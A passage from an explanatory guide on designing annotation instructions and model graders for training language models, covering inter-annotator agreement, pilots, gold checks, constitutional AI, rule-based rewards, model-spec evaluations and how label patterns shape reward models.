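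Three master's students labelled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets and met after each set. On the first set, Krippendorff's alpha for whether a tweet contained such an argument was 0.018, which is close to chance. From the second set on, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion. For the third set, the researchers defined which subtopics of Covid and immigration counted as controversial and gave examples, and alpha on that set was 0.454.

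The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the students were also getting more practice, no comparison group kept using the original instructions, and the sets were small. If two annotators agree on 75% of 40 items and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.77. With 200 items, the interval is 0.38 to 0.62. Small sets are fine for finding disagreements to discuss, but the final round needs a larger set if the designers plan to publish the score.

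On the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute this to one student whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of a set, and they left that student out of the main project. This explanation only partly fits the figures, because that student agreed closely with one of the others on the fourth set (a kappa of 0.746). Much of the disagreement must therefore have involved the third student.

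For the main project, five annotators labelled a shared reference set and discussed it. The researchers then added examples of common argument types to the guidelines and made no further changes. Alpha for the finished dataset was 0.516. Piloting had made the labels more consistent, but annotators still reconstructed unstated arguments differently, as the researchers had expected.

### Why each round needs new items

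Annotators who have discussed the wedding item will agree on it next time because they remember what the group decided. Their agreement won't show whether the revised instructions would help anyone else.

Annotators can agree more when they label the same items again, even without discussing them. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, three annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers selected 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and added 30 texts with less disagreement. Four months later, two of the annotators scored all 250 again. The correlation between their scores on these texts rose from below 0.25 to 0.678 (1 would mean the scores rise and fall together perfectly).

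The researchers wanted to find out why the annotators' scores had differed so much. If they had also rewritten the definition of subjectivity between rounds of scoring, they might have mistakenly credited the new wording with the improvement. Texts chosen for extreme disagreement include many that someone gave an unusual score, and people often don't repeat such scores, so agreement can improve even if the definition stays the same.

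High agreement in a pilot can fail to carry over to the main project. In the Estonian pilot, two annotators' scores for 60 texts had a correlation of 0.86. In the main project, the correlations between pairs of annotators were only 0.53 to 0.63. Twenty of the pilot texts came from two news outlets that the researchers chose as opposite extremes, which probably made them easier to score. One annotator in the main project also gave 625 of the 1,000 texts a score of exactly 0 or 100. A pilot with more annotators would have been more likely to include someone who used the scale this way.

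### Testing the document on a newcomer

People who have worked on several rounds share an understanding that may not be in the written instructions. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, had psychologists judge whether news articles and Reddit posts expressed stigma about mental illness. In the second round, three experienced annotators agreed at 0.62 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score that is less sensitive than kappa to rare labels. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced one professor, and agreement fell to 0.22. Agreement between the two annotators who stayed barely changed (0.52 and 0.49).

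The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These figures imply that the new annotator also flagged about nine in ten of the texts that each of the others flagged, and therefore recognised much the same stigma but had a lower threshold for labelling it. Agreement scores alone wouldn't have shown this, so designers should also count how often each annotator answers "yes".

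To make the threshold clearer, the researchers had introduced a rule in the same round telling annotators to separate texts that display stigma from those that only discuss or criticise it. The texts were also new, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either the rule or the newcomer. Still, the returning pair's steady agreement suggests that the texts weren't much harder.

Before finalizing the instructions, designers should give them to someone who has heard none of the discussions. If that person's answers differ sharply from the group's, the instructions are missing something the group knows.

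New annotators can then train on items the group has already settled, comparing their answers with the group's reasons. They should spend most of this time on borderline cases. Baes and colleagues gave their annotators an exercise of this kind before the fourth round, after finding that the annotators confused stigma someone expresses with stigma someone experiences. A final test on unfamiliar items shows whether a trainee has learned the rule or only memorised the answers.

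### Four causes of agreement and disagreement

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Consistency is Key* that designers tell differing views from confusion by giving annotators some of the same items again later. Designers can then compare how much annotators agree with one another and how much each agrees with their own earlier answers.

| | Annotators disagree with one another | Annotators agree with one another |
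|---|---|---|
| **They repeat their earlier answers** | They probably hold different views | The item and instructions are probably clear |
| **They change their earlier answers** | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is careless | They share an error, or their values have changed |

Suppose half the annotators say that reply A excuses the user too easily and half say it doesn't. If each annotator gives the same answer again two weeks later, more training is unlikely to help, and the designers need to either write a rule that settles the question or keep both answers. If many annotators change their answers, the definition of "too easily" is probably unclear, or the annotators need more information about the siblings.

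Abercrombie and colleagues tested how consistently people label by having 16 American crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four datasets and had all caused high disagreement before. On average, the workers repeated their own answers 74.2% of the time and agreed with one another 66.7% of the time.

When annotators judged whether posts were offensive, they disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.6% of the time. For a yes/no question, this means that only about a fifth of the disagreement between people came from stable differences between them, and the rest came from each person's own inconsistency. That share would probably be different for ordinary items, but it is a reason not to treat every disagreement as a difference in perspective.

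The table is a reasonable guide to what to investigate, but it isn't a proven test. Abercrombie and colleagues had two researchers sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and found that these categories didn't explain the agreement scores. The two researchers often disagreed on the sorting, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the dataset, so the experiment couldn't show much either way. Designers should ask annotators about their reasons before deciding which cause applies.

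When annotators label the same texts twice to check their consistency, two weeks between rounds is a practical minimum for most projects. Earlier studies cited by Abercrombie and colleagues found that people become less consistent as the interval grows, partly because they can no longer rely on memory. In an Estonian study, annotators recognised some texts after four months but didn't remember the scores they had given.

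### Experts, crowdworkers and annotators' identities

Experts are better for questions that depend on specialist knowledge, such as whether a reply is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. They can also be stricter than other people, as the communication experts in Kumar's study were about empathy. But expertise doesn't guarantee a shared standard, since the newcomer in the stigma project was studying stigma for a doctorate. Crowdworkers are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers, so they are more useful for learning how a varied public would judge a reply.

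Annotators' identities and beliefs can affect their labels even when they all read the same question. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), the 641-person toxicity study mentioned earlier, annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A filter trained mainly on their labels could remove harmless posts by Black writers and leave anti-Black insults in place.

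For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India. With this many ratings, researchers can see whether one group tends to find a reply less safe than another.

Ordinary projects have too few annotators per item to represent small groups reliably. Suppose a group makes up 15% of the workforce and the designers choose five annotators at random for each item. About 44% of the panels will include nobody from the group, and less than 3% will have a majority from it. If the designers keep only the majority's answer, the group's shared view will almost never determine a label by itself.

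Identity is still a poor guide to how any one person will answer. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues found that adding demographic information to models of individual annotators didn't significantly improve predictions of toxicity labels. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained language models to predict people's answers on five tasks. The models improved mostly by learning how particular annotators behaved, and learned little about demographic groups.

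These results don't contradict Sap's, because groups can differ on average while their members vary widely. Designers should therefore recruit a broad group of annotators and not assume that one woman or one conservative can represent all the others. They should also ask about annotators' relevant beliefs, as well as their age, gender and race, if the annotators agree to share them.

### Checks that punish dissent

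Designers often mix items with gold labels into the main project. Annotators who get too many of these wrong receive a warning, more training or no further work. These checks can catch people who click at random, but they depend on each gold item having one right answer.

Suppose a project uses ten gold items and removes anyone who gets fewer than eight right. The instructions settle six of them. The other four are disputed moral questions, like the one about the wedding, and their gold labels record the majority view. A careful annotator who disagrees with the majority on all four will score six and be removed. Someone who shares the majority's views but misreads one item in ten will pass about 93% of the time.

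After a few weeks, the remaining annotators will agree more with one another, and the designers may think quality has improved. But in a project meant to measure public opinion, the check against gold items will have removed some of the opinions. The check can also do harm in a project with a written policy if the policy doesn't determine the correct labels for those items.

Gold items should come only from cases where the answer follows from the instructions, and annotators should be able to see and challenge the reason for each answer. For a descriptive project, simple attention checks are safer. For example, annotators can notice that a reply about the wrong user is irrelevant, whatever their views on family duty.

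Repeated items can't replace gold labels if the designers require perfect consistency. The most consistent annotator in Abercrombie's study gave the same answer again on 81.5% of repeated items, so a rule that removed anyone who contradicted themselves would have removed everyone. Designers can instead compare annotators on the same repeated items and talk to anyone who is unusually inconsistent.

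### Working conditions

Even well-tested instructions produce poor labels if annotators don't have time to use them. In Ruggeri's study, for example, guideline-centred annotation took two and a half times as long as the ordinary method. If a company switched to it but kept the same payment per item, annotators' hourly pay would fall by 60%, and they would have a strong reason to stop consulting the guidelines.

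Even well-paid annotators can be given inconsistent guidelines. Tom's Hardware puts the pay on Project Lily at over $50 an hour and reports that one reviewer described the work as "very rote" and said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. This is only one reviewer's account, but changing guidelines can produce conflicting labels even when every annotator follows them. If the rule on warmth changes on a Wednesday, for example, labels from Tuesday and Thursday may conflict, and without version numbers the conflict looks like ordinary disagreement.

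Designers sometimes have to change the frozen instructions because a new kind of item appears. They should then collect several changes into one dated version, check them for contradictions and relabel the earlier items that the changes affect.

Some contractors respond to the tedium by having a chatbot do the work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost work for using AI. One said using AI was common, though Cox doesn't establish how many people do it. A contractor who admitted using AI said they "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors, said it removes people as soon as it confirms they used AI for a task.

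A project can openly show annotators a model's suggestions, but if contractors secretly consult a chatbot, the designers will mistake its judgement for a person's. This is a particular problem for labels about flattery or coldness, because the labels may be meant to correct habits that chatbots share.

Other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, AI-style punctuation or unusually fast work. The rules Cox quotes describe detection software as unreliable and forbid these reviewers to use it. Reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than one clue, and may not tell people why they are under suspicion. Keeping the signs secret makes them harder to evade, but also makes an accusation harder to answer for someone who naturally writes that way. Because the signs are mostly in written comments, reviewers would miss a contractor who copies a chatbot's ratings and writes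 the comments unaided.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing a reply at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered much because hundreds of others were rating replies too. But only people who label the same item can outvote a bad label, and many projects assign just three to five people to each item. HelpSteer3 removes outlying choices, which offers some protection.

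Rewriting the instructions won't fix disagreement caused by careless answers. If careful annotators agree on 85% of yes/no items and one annotator in ten starts answering at random, average agreement falls to about 78%. Before revising a definition, designers should check whether a few people account for most of the disagreement, and ask those people about their workload.

### Annotation rules in China

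China legally requires some of these practices. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, providers that use manual annotation during development must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules. They must also assess annotation quality, check samples for accuracy, and train and supervise annotators. Under Article 19, they must explain these rules to the authorities if asked during an inspection.

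*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to train and test annotators and give them enough time for each task. The same person may not both label and review within one task. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, but checking a sample is enough for labels that teach the model ordinary tasks.

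A national standard devoted to annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers the security of annotation platforms, rules, staff and checking. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so it doesn't bind companies the way the 2023 measures do.

The requirements for training, time and independent review would improve many projects elsewhere, but they don't make the moral standard easier to challenge. Annotation rules must comply with the measures, which require content to uphold "core socialist values", so annotators apply a political standard that neither they nor the company chose. Article 19 gives inspectors access to the rules but doesn't require companies to publish them.

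## Having a language model apply the same instructions

Developers increasingly give their written criteria to a model grader, a language model that labels or scores replies in place of a person. The grader can receive the same definitions, questions, scales and examples as an annotator. People still write the criteria, label a reference set to test the grader, and check the cases where the grader disagrees with those labels. Companies also still pay annotators, as in OpenAI's Project Lily.

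### Written principles that produce preference labels

Anthropic's crowdworkers originally decided for themselves what "harmful" meant. As a 2023 post, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, explains, this kind of feedback determined the model's values only implicitly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers' judgements of harm with a short list of written principles. The method has six steps:

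1. People write the principles. One might ask for the reply that is less likely to encourage harmful behaviour.
2. A model answers requests designed to provoke bad replies. It then receives one of the principles, with instructions to criticise its own reply and rewrite it.
3. The developers train the model to imitate the rewritten replies.
4. The trained model writes two replies to each new request. A grader receives the request, both replies and one principle drawn at random, and has to choose A or B.
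5. The probabilities that the grader gives to "A" and "B" become the label.
6. The developers combine these labels with human comparisons of helpfulness, and the rest of the training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose the grader receives the wedding item with a principle about honesty. It might give a probability of 0.2 to reply A, which reassures the user, and 0.8 to reply B, which says the sister has reason to feel hurt. With a principle about comforting people in distress instead, it might give reply A 0.7. Over many items, the reward model learns a blend of the principles. If eight principles mention honesty and two mention comfort, honesty will probably count for more, even if nobody intended that.

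Anthropic claimed in a 2023 post that the method makes a model's values easier to understand and adjust. This is true of the principles, which anyone can read and edit. But someone still has to read the grader's labels to find out how it interprets the principles.

### Yes-or-no propositions combined into a score

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) asks the grader narrower questions, partly because human annotators had filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When they compared replies about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no help to someone in another country.

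The designers first decide what a good reply to each type of request looks like. For example, a refusal might need a brief apology and no criticism of the user. They then break this description into true-or-false propositions about a reply, such as "The reply apologises" and "The reply is judgmental". A language model acting as the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the reply's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. To set the weights, the designers use example replies whose correct ranking follows from the rules. During training, they add this score to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. Researchers also label a small set of replies by hand and use it to improve the grader's prompts.

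The example below applies this method to the case of the user who wanted a fake text from their mother saying she was in hospital. The propositions, weights and scores are invented.

| | Weight | Forgery | Refusal | Honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the user deceive someone | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Declines to write the lie | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Offers an honest way to reach the same goal | +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
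| Criticises the user | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Score from the rules** | | −4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Helpfulness score | | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | −1 | 1 | 4.6 |

Unlike a harm label, the total distinguishes the bare refusal from the honest alternative, but the ranking depends on the weights. If helping to deceive someone subtracted only 1 point, the forgery would total 2 and rank above the refusal, even though the grader's answers would be the same. Designers should therefore test the weights on replies that people have ranked, including some very helpful replies that have a serious fault.

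Equal weights can also be a poor choice. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small model to imitate 4,000 example replies. It then beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons, ignoring ties. Further training to maximise the average of a grader's helpfulness and harmlessness scores reduced this to 73.8%. Training it instead to maximise a weighted combination of these scores and a few other features, with weights learned from the examples, raised the figure to 85.8%. Another language model judged all the comparisons, so people might not have seen the same differences.

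### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude can serve as criteria for both people and model graders. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, said in a talk that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as direct instructions to a model. Speaking for himself, he said they can also guide the people who help create the data (Carlsmith, 2026).

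The two companies' documents differ in style and intended reader.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | People, including staff, users and policymakers | The model, Claude |
| Form | Rules and defaults with levels of authority, plus paired examples | Explained reasons and priorities, plus a few absolute prohibitions |
| Stated use | A target for training and a standard for evaluation | Writing training conversations and replies, and ranking possible replies |
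| Kindness and honesty | Be polite, but avoid white lies that amount to sycophancy | Almost no lying, including white lies |

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that Claude uses the document to produce the training material, including the rankings. This extends the 2022 method, but the document now explains its reasons instead of listing standalone principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives less detail about training because the company deliberately keeps the exact training method out of the Spec. Neither account says how many human labels are still used.

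The Model Spec looks more like ordinary annotation instructions. Many of its examples pair a good reply with a bad one for a request near a boundary. OpenAI also has a useful test for a rule, which is whether one reader can write a reply that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it. Designers could try this test on their own instructions before a pilot.

Graders need the whole conversation to apply the Spec, because users and developers can override many of its defaults. A cruel joke about the user normally breaks the rule against abuse, but it is acceptable if the user asked for a roast.

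Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is harder to use as a checklist because it generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Its example of a risky rule is "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". A grader could check this rule consistently, but Askell and colleagues fear that a model trained to follow it even when it doesn't help the user might learn to put covering itself ahead of the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding and don't cite an experiment for it there. They also accept that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Designers of emotion labels face the same choice, since "mentions a therapist" is easy to label but "recommends a therapist when this user would benefit" is closer to what they want.

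A grader would also label some replies differently depending on which document it applied. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to express something like emotions where appropriate, if it has them, while taking care not to overclaim feelings. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow include one against claiming opinions or emotions. "I find this sad too" might pass under the first document and fail under the second. Anyone who reuses a grader's labels needs to know which version of which document the grader used.

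### How OpenAI checks its grader

In OpenAI's evaluation suite, a model grades replies against the Model Spec, but people still review the tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. Models helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. Every conversation has a short rubric describing what following the clause would mean in that case. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation, the reply and the rubric. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

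To check the rubrics, people label sample replies as compliant or not, and the researchers compare these labels with the grader's. Someone then reviews each disagreement to find out whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong, which is better than assuming that the person is right. Good pilot rounds sort disagreements by cause in a similar way.

Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they don't reflect how common or important each situation is. The scores also call for caution because GPT-5 Thinking graded its own replies. It scored two points higher than the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its replies may have been better, but a grader can also miss faults that it makes itself. People or another company's model could regrade a sample to check.

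### What SpecEval found

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside audit, tested 16 models from six developers against 118 statements from three companies' documents. GPT-4.1 wrote prompts to test each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement, or 2,360 in all. Three models then judged whether each reply complied with the statement.

On their own companies' documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84%, GPT-4.1 scored 74% (the paper also gives 79%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 64%. Newer versions weren't consistently better than older ones. All these models are now old, and the Anthropic document was the 2023 constitution.

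The ranking of companies is of limited use. For Google, the researchers used the Sparrow rules from 2022, which the company may never have meant Gemini to follow. They also chose prompts on which GPT-4.1's replies had received a range of scores, so the percentages don't measure how often models break the rules in everyday use.

The judges' mistakes are more useful to anyone writing criteria. One statement in the Model Spec required models to help prevent imminent harm, but only with generic advice and a disclaimer that they lack expertise. In one test, the judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to both the judges' literal interpretation and the wording of the statement. A human annotator might have noticed the absurd result and asked about it. The judges did better with the rule that refusals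 should be short and not preachy, qualities that are visible in the text.

The short rubrics in OpenAI's later suite are one remedy for literal readings. Guo and Wolfe found that adding them made grading more accurate, even though the Spec should in theory be enough on its own. Designers can also grade the same replies with and without a rubric. If the results differ, the main document probably needs a clearer rule or example.

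### When annotators see a model's suggestions

Some projects try to combine a model's speed with human judgement by asking people to review the model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt.

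One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
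| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain-text suggestions) |

The suggestions didn't save time, although annotators may have spent some of the extra seconds answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also changed the labels considerably. GPT-4's answers stayed the same, so its F1 score rose only because annotators' answers moved towards them. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the reviewed labels would conclude that it was much better at the task than a developer who tested it against the unassisted labels. Llama 3.1's score rose by a similar amount when annotators saw its suggestions.

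Annotators with suggestions did no worse on questions that checked their understanding, and they felt more confident, so careless work doesn't easily explain the result. The suggestions may have improved some labels, since the experiment doesn't establish which set of labels was more accurate. But the reviewed labels can't be used as an independent test of the model that suggested them.

A model's influence on annotators is a bigger problem for subjective labels because there may be no outside fact to expose it. The theme "Basing decisions on data" appeared in 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with plain-text suggestions, which could change a researcher's conclusion about why people got vaccinated. If a model suggested "not dismissive" for a cold reply, several annotators might accept the suggestion. They would appear to have agreed independently, and their higher agreement would look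 like a sign of quality.

Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, and they propose showing the model's confidence or alternative answers. A simpler precaution is to record the annotator's answer both before and after showing the suggestion. The experiment didn't test this, but it would at least let designers measure how often people change their minds.

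### When to use a model grader

Model graders are most useful when a project has a long written standard. OpenAI's grader receives the whole Model Spec for every reply, while a person paid by the item has little reason to reread even ten pages. If the standard changes, developers can also regrade old replies without recruiting anyone. On some questions, model graders' judgments are closer to those of experts than crowdworkers' judgments are, as Kumar's results on empathy showed.

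Language models are also more consistent than human annotators in that they don't get tired or bring a different personal history to each item. Their scores can still vary between runs, so OpenAI takes the median of five. The order of options can also affect the scores, so Wiliński and colleagues had their judge compare each pair of replies in both orders and counted it as a tie if the answer changed.

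But repeated runs don't remove an error that occurs every time. When five people each have a 10% chance of misjudging an item, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. A single grader that consistently misreads the same 10% of items will still get all of them wrong after five runs. Using a second model may not help much. In Schroeder's study, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's better (an F1 score of 0.62) than either model's matched the unassisted majority (0.47 and 0.44). Some of that gap may come from noise in the human labels, but errors shared by the two models would also produce it.

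Graders can also favour familiar replies. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each scored their own replies slightly higher on their own company's documents. Models' labels also change more than people's when a definition changes, so a careless phrase can distort them more.

A grader also gives a narrower range of views than human annotators do. Asking one model about the wedding a hundred times won't show how the public is divided. In Coyne's terms, a grader can be an extension of the designers, but its answers are weak evidence of what a community believes, and it has no authority to represent anyone. So developers should use graders to apply standards they have already chosen, and ask people when they want to learn what people think.

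### Comparing a grader with people question by question

An overall agreement score can hide a question on which the grader fails. The following check is more informative:

1. Have at least three people label about 200 replies without seeing the grader's answers. Add extra examples of rare faults, and report their results separately.
2. Use half the replies to improve the grader's prompt and keep the other half for the final test.
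3. For each question, compare every pair of people, then compare the grader with each person separately, not with the group's median.
4. Compare how often people and the grader answer "yes", and count how many of the faults people found the grader also found.
5. Read the disagreements and decide whether the criterion, the grader or the person was wrong.
6. Repeat the test whenever the grader or the instructions change.

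The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Question | Kappa between people | Kappa between grader and people | People's "yes" | Grader's "yes" | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply suggest a practical step? | 0.75 | 0.74 | 40% | 41% | Use the grader and check a sample |
| Is the reply preachy? | 0.62 | 0.42 | 15% | 30% | Add borderline examples and test again |
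| Does the reply dismiss a feeling? | 0.55 | 0.15 | 10% | 3% | Keep using people |
| Does the reply excuse the user too easily? | 0.25 | 0.24 | 45% | 48% | Write a clearer rule, or keep people's different answers |

On the question about dismissing a feeling, the grader and people would agree on about 89% of replies because most replies aren't dismissive, but the grader would find only about one in eight of the replies that people flagged. On the last question, about excusing the user too easily, the grader does about as well as a person. That doesn't justify using it, because people disagree about what counts as excusing the user too easily, and automating the question would apply one model's answer before the designers have settled the dispute.

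## How the instructions change the trained model

Training turns each choice a person or model grader makes into a difference between two scores. This calculation explains why some bad labels do little damage while others reverse what the model learns.

### From choices to scores

A reward model gives reply A one score and reply B another. In the standard formula, the probability that an annotator will choose A is the logistic function of the gap between the scores:

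probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. If a share p of annotators choose A, the gap that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

Bai, Jones and colleagues checked how well reward model scores predicted people's choices between responses from Anthropic's early assistant. For models trained only on helpfulness labels, the predicted probabilities very closely matched how often people chose each response. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scored response a little more often than predicted.

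If 80% of careful annotators prefer reply A, the gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. Suppose tired annotators then flip 15% of the labels at random by clicking the wrong button. The share for A becomes 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%, and the gap falls to about 0.90. Most labels still favor A, and random flips can't change that unless they affect more than half of the labels.

An instruction can do more harm with a similar number of changed labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an accurate reply to a warmer, less accurate one, which gives the accurate reply a log-odds lead of 0.41. An instruction to reward warmth then leads 30% of the people who preferred the accurate reply to switch. Support for it falls to 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%, and its lead becomes −0.32. Training now favours the less accurate reply, even though only 18% of all annotators changed their answer, because they all switched in the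 same direction.

Hiring more annotators helps with the random flips and makes the tilt towards warmth more certain to win:

| Chance that a majority picks the reply that careful annotators first preferred | 5 annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips (71% choose it) | 85% | over 99.9% |
| Warmth instruction (42% choose it) | 35% | about 5% |

Random errors can change which reply wins, because developers often add other scores to the reward model's. If a second score favors B by 1 point, A wins overall when the reward model puts it ahead by 1.39, but loses when random errors shrink that lead to 0.90. However, a developer who can estimate the error rate, for example from repeated items, can work out the original share: (0.71 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 80%. A developer can't tell from the tilted labels alone that support for the accurate reply was once 60%, and would need labels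 made under different instructions to find out.

Anthropic's crowdworkers shared a tendency to prefer replies with web links that didn't work, even though their instructions told them that "lying isn't helpful". The researchers didn't expect them to check many facts.

### Majority votes and the spread of opinion

Designers who collect several labels per item can train the model on all of them or only on the majority label. This choice affects the size of the gap. The table assumes many similar items, each labeled by five independent annotators.

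| Share who choose a reply | Gap from individual labels | Gap from majority votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 71% | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 42% | −0.32 | −0.61 |

Majority voting roughly doubles every gap between the shares of majority and minority labels. This is useful if the question has one right answer and the minority labels are mistakes. On a moral question that divides people 60 to 40, it makes the majority look larger than it is. Voting also roughly doubles the effect of an instruction that shifts all annotators toward the same answer.

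Individual labels still leave out how strongly people feel. Anthropic's form let crowdworkers record the strength of each preference, but Bai, Jones and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. If 80% of annotators find reply A slightly clearer and 20% find it cruel, the gap is still 1.39.

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) compared combined and individual labels on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. One classifier was trained on a single combined label for each post and had no information about how the annotators had disagreed. It was still less confident in that label when more of them had disagreed, with correlations between confidence and agreement of 0.37 to 0.45. This may be because disputed posts resemble posts with the opposite label.

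A second model learned to predict each annotator's own label. On posts where the first classifier had given the combined label less than a 50% chance, the second model was more confident about minority votes than majority ones. Anand and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned from views that the combined labels discard. The choice of posts probably explains part of the result. With only two labels, a classifier that gives the majority's label less than a 50% chance favours the minority's, and another model given the same text is likely to favour it too.

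Some evidence also suggests that keeping uncertainty in the labels improves training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that training on the grader's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the grader reasoned step by step first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 anyway, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, the reward model then learns a gap of at most 0.41. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme replies. Designers could train on the shares of human votes in the same way, although a grader's doubt differs from disagreement between people.

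A language model can give one-sided replies even when the scores used to train it record disagreement among annotators. Training moves the model towards whichever reply scores higher, so even a 60% preference can lead it to give the same verdict on a disputed case nearly every time. If developers want the model to tell users that people disagree about such cases, they need to show annotators replies that do so and explain in the instructions when such replies are better.

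### Five layouts of one hate speech task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how the layout of a labelling task affects the models trained on the labels. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to judge 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which used the same definitions and examples and differed only in layout. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

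| Version | Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's accuracy, offensive | Model's accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One screen per tweet; tick either label, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| 2 | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| 3 | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
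| 4 | Hate speech for up to 50 tweets, then offensive language for the same tweets | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| 5 | Offensive language for up to 50 tweets, then hate speech for the same tweets | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, separately on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets. They tested each resulting model on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five versions, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The accuracy figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative labels, so guessing would score 0.5.

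Annotators gave both labels least often in version 1. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or treated the two labels as alternatives because they saw them together. In version 4, annotators reached the question about offensive language in the second half of the session and answered yes less often than those who began with it in version 5. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

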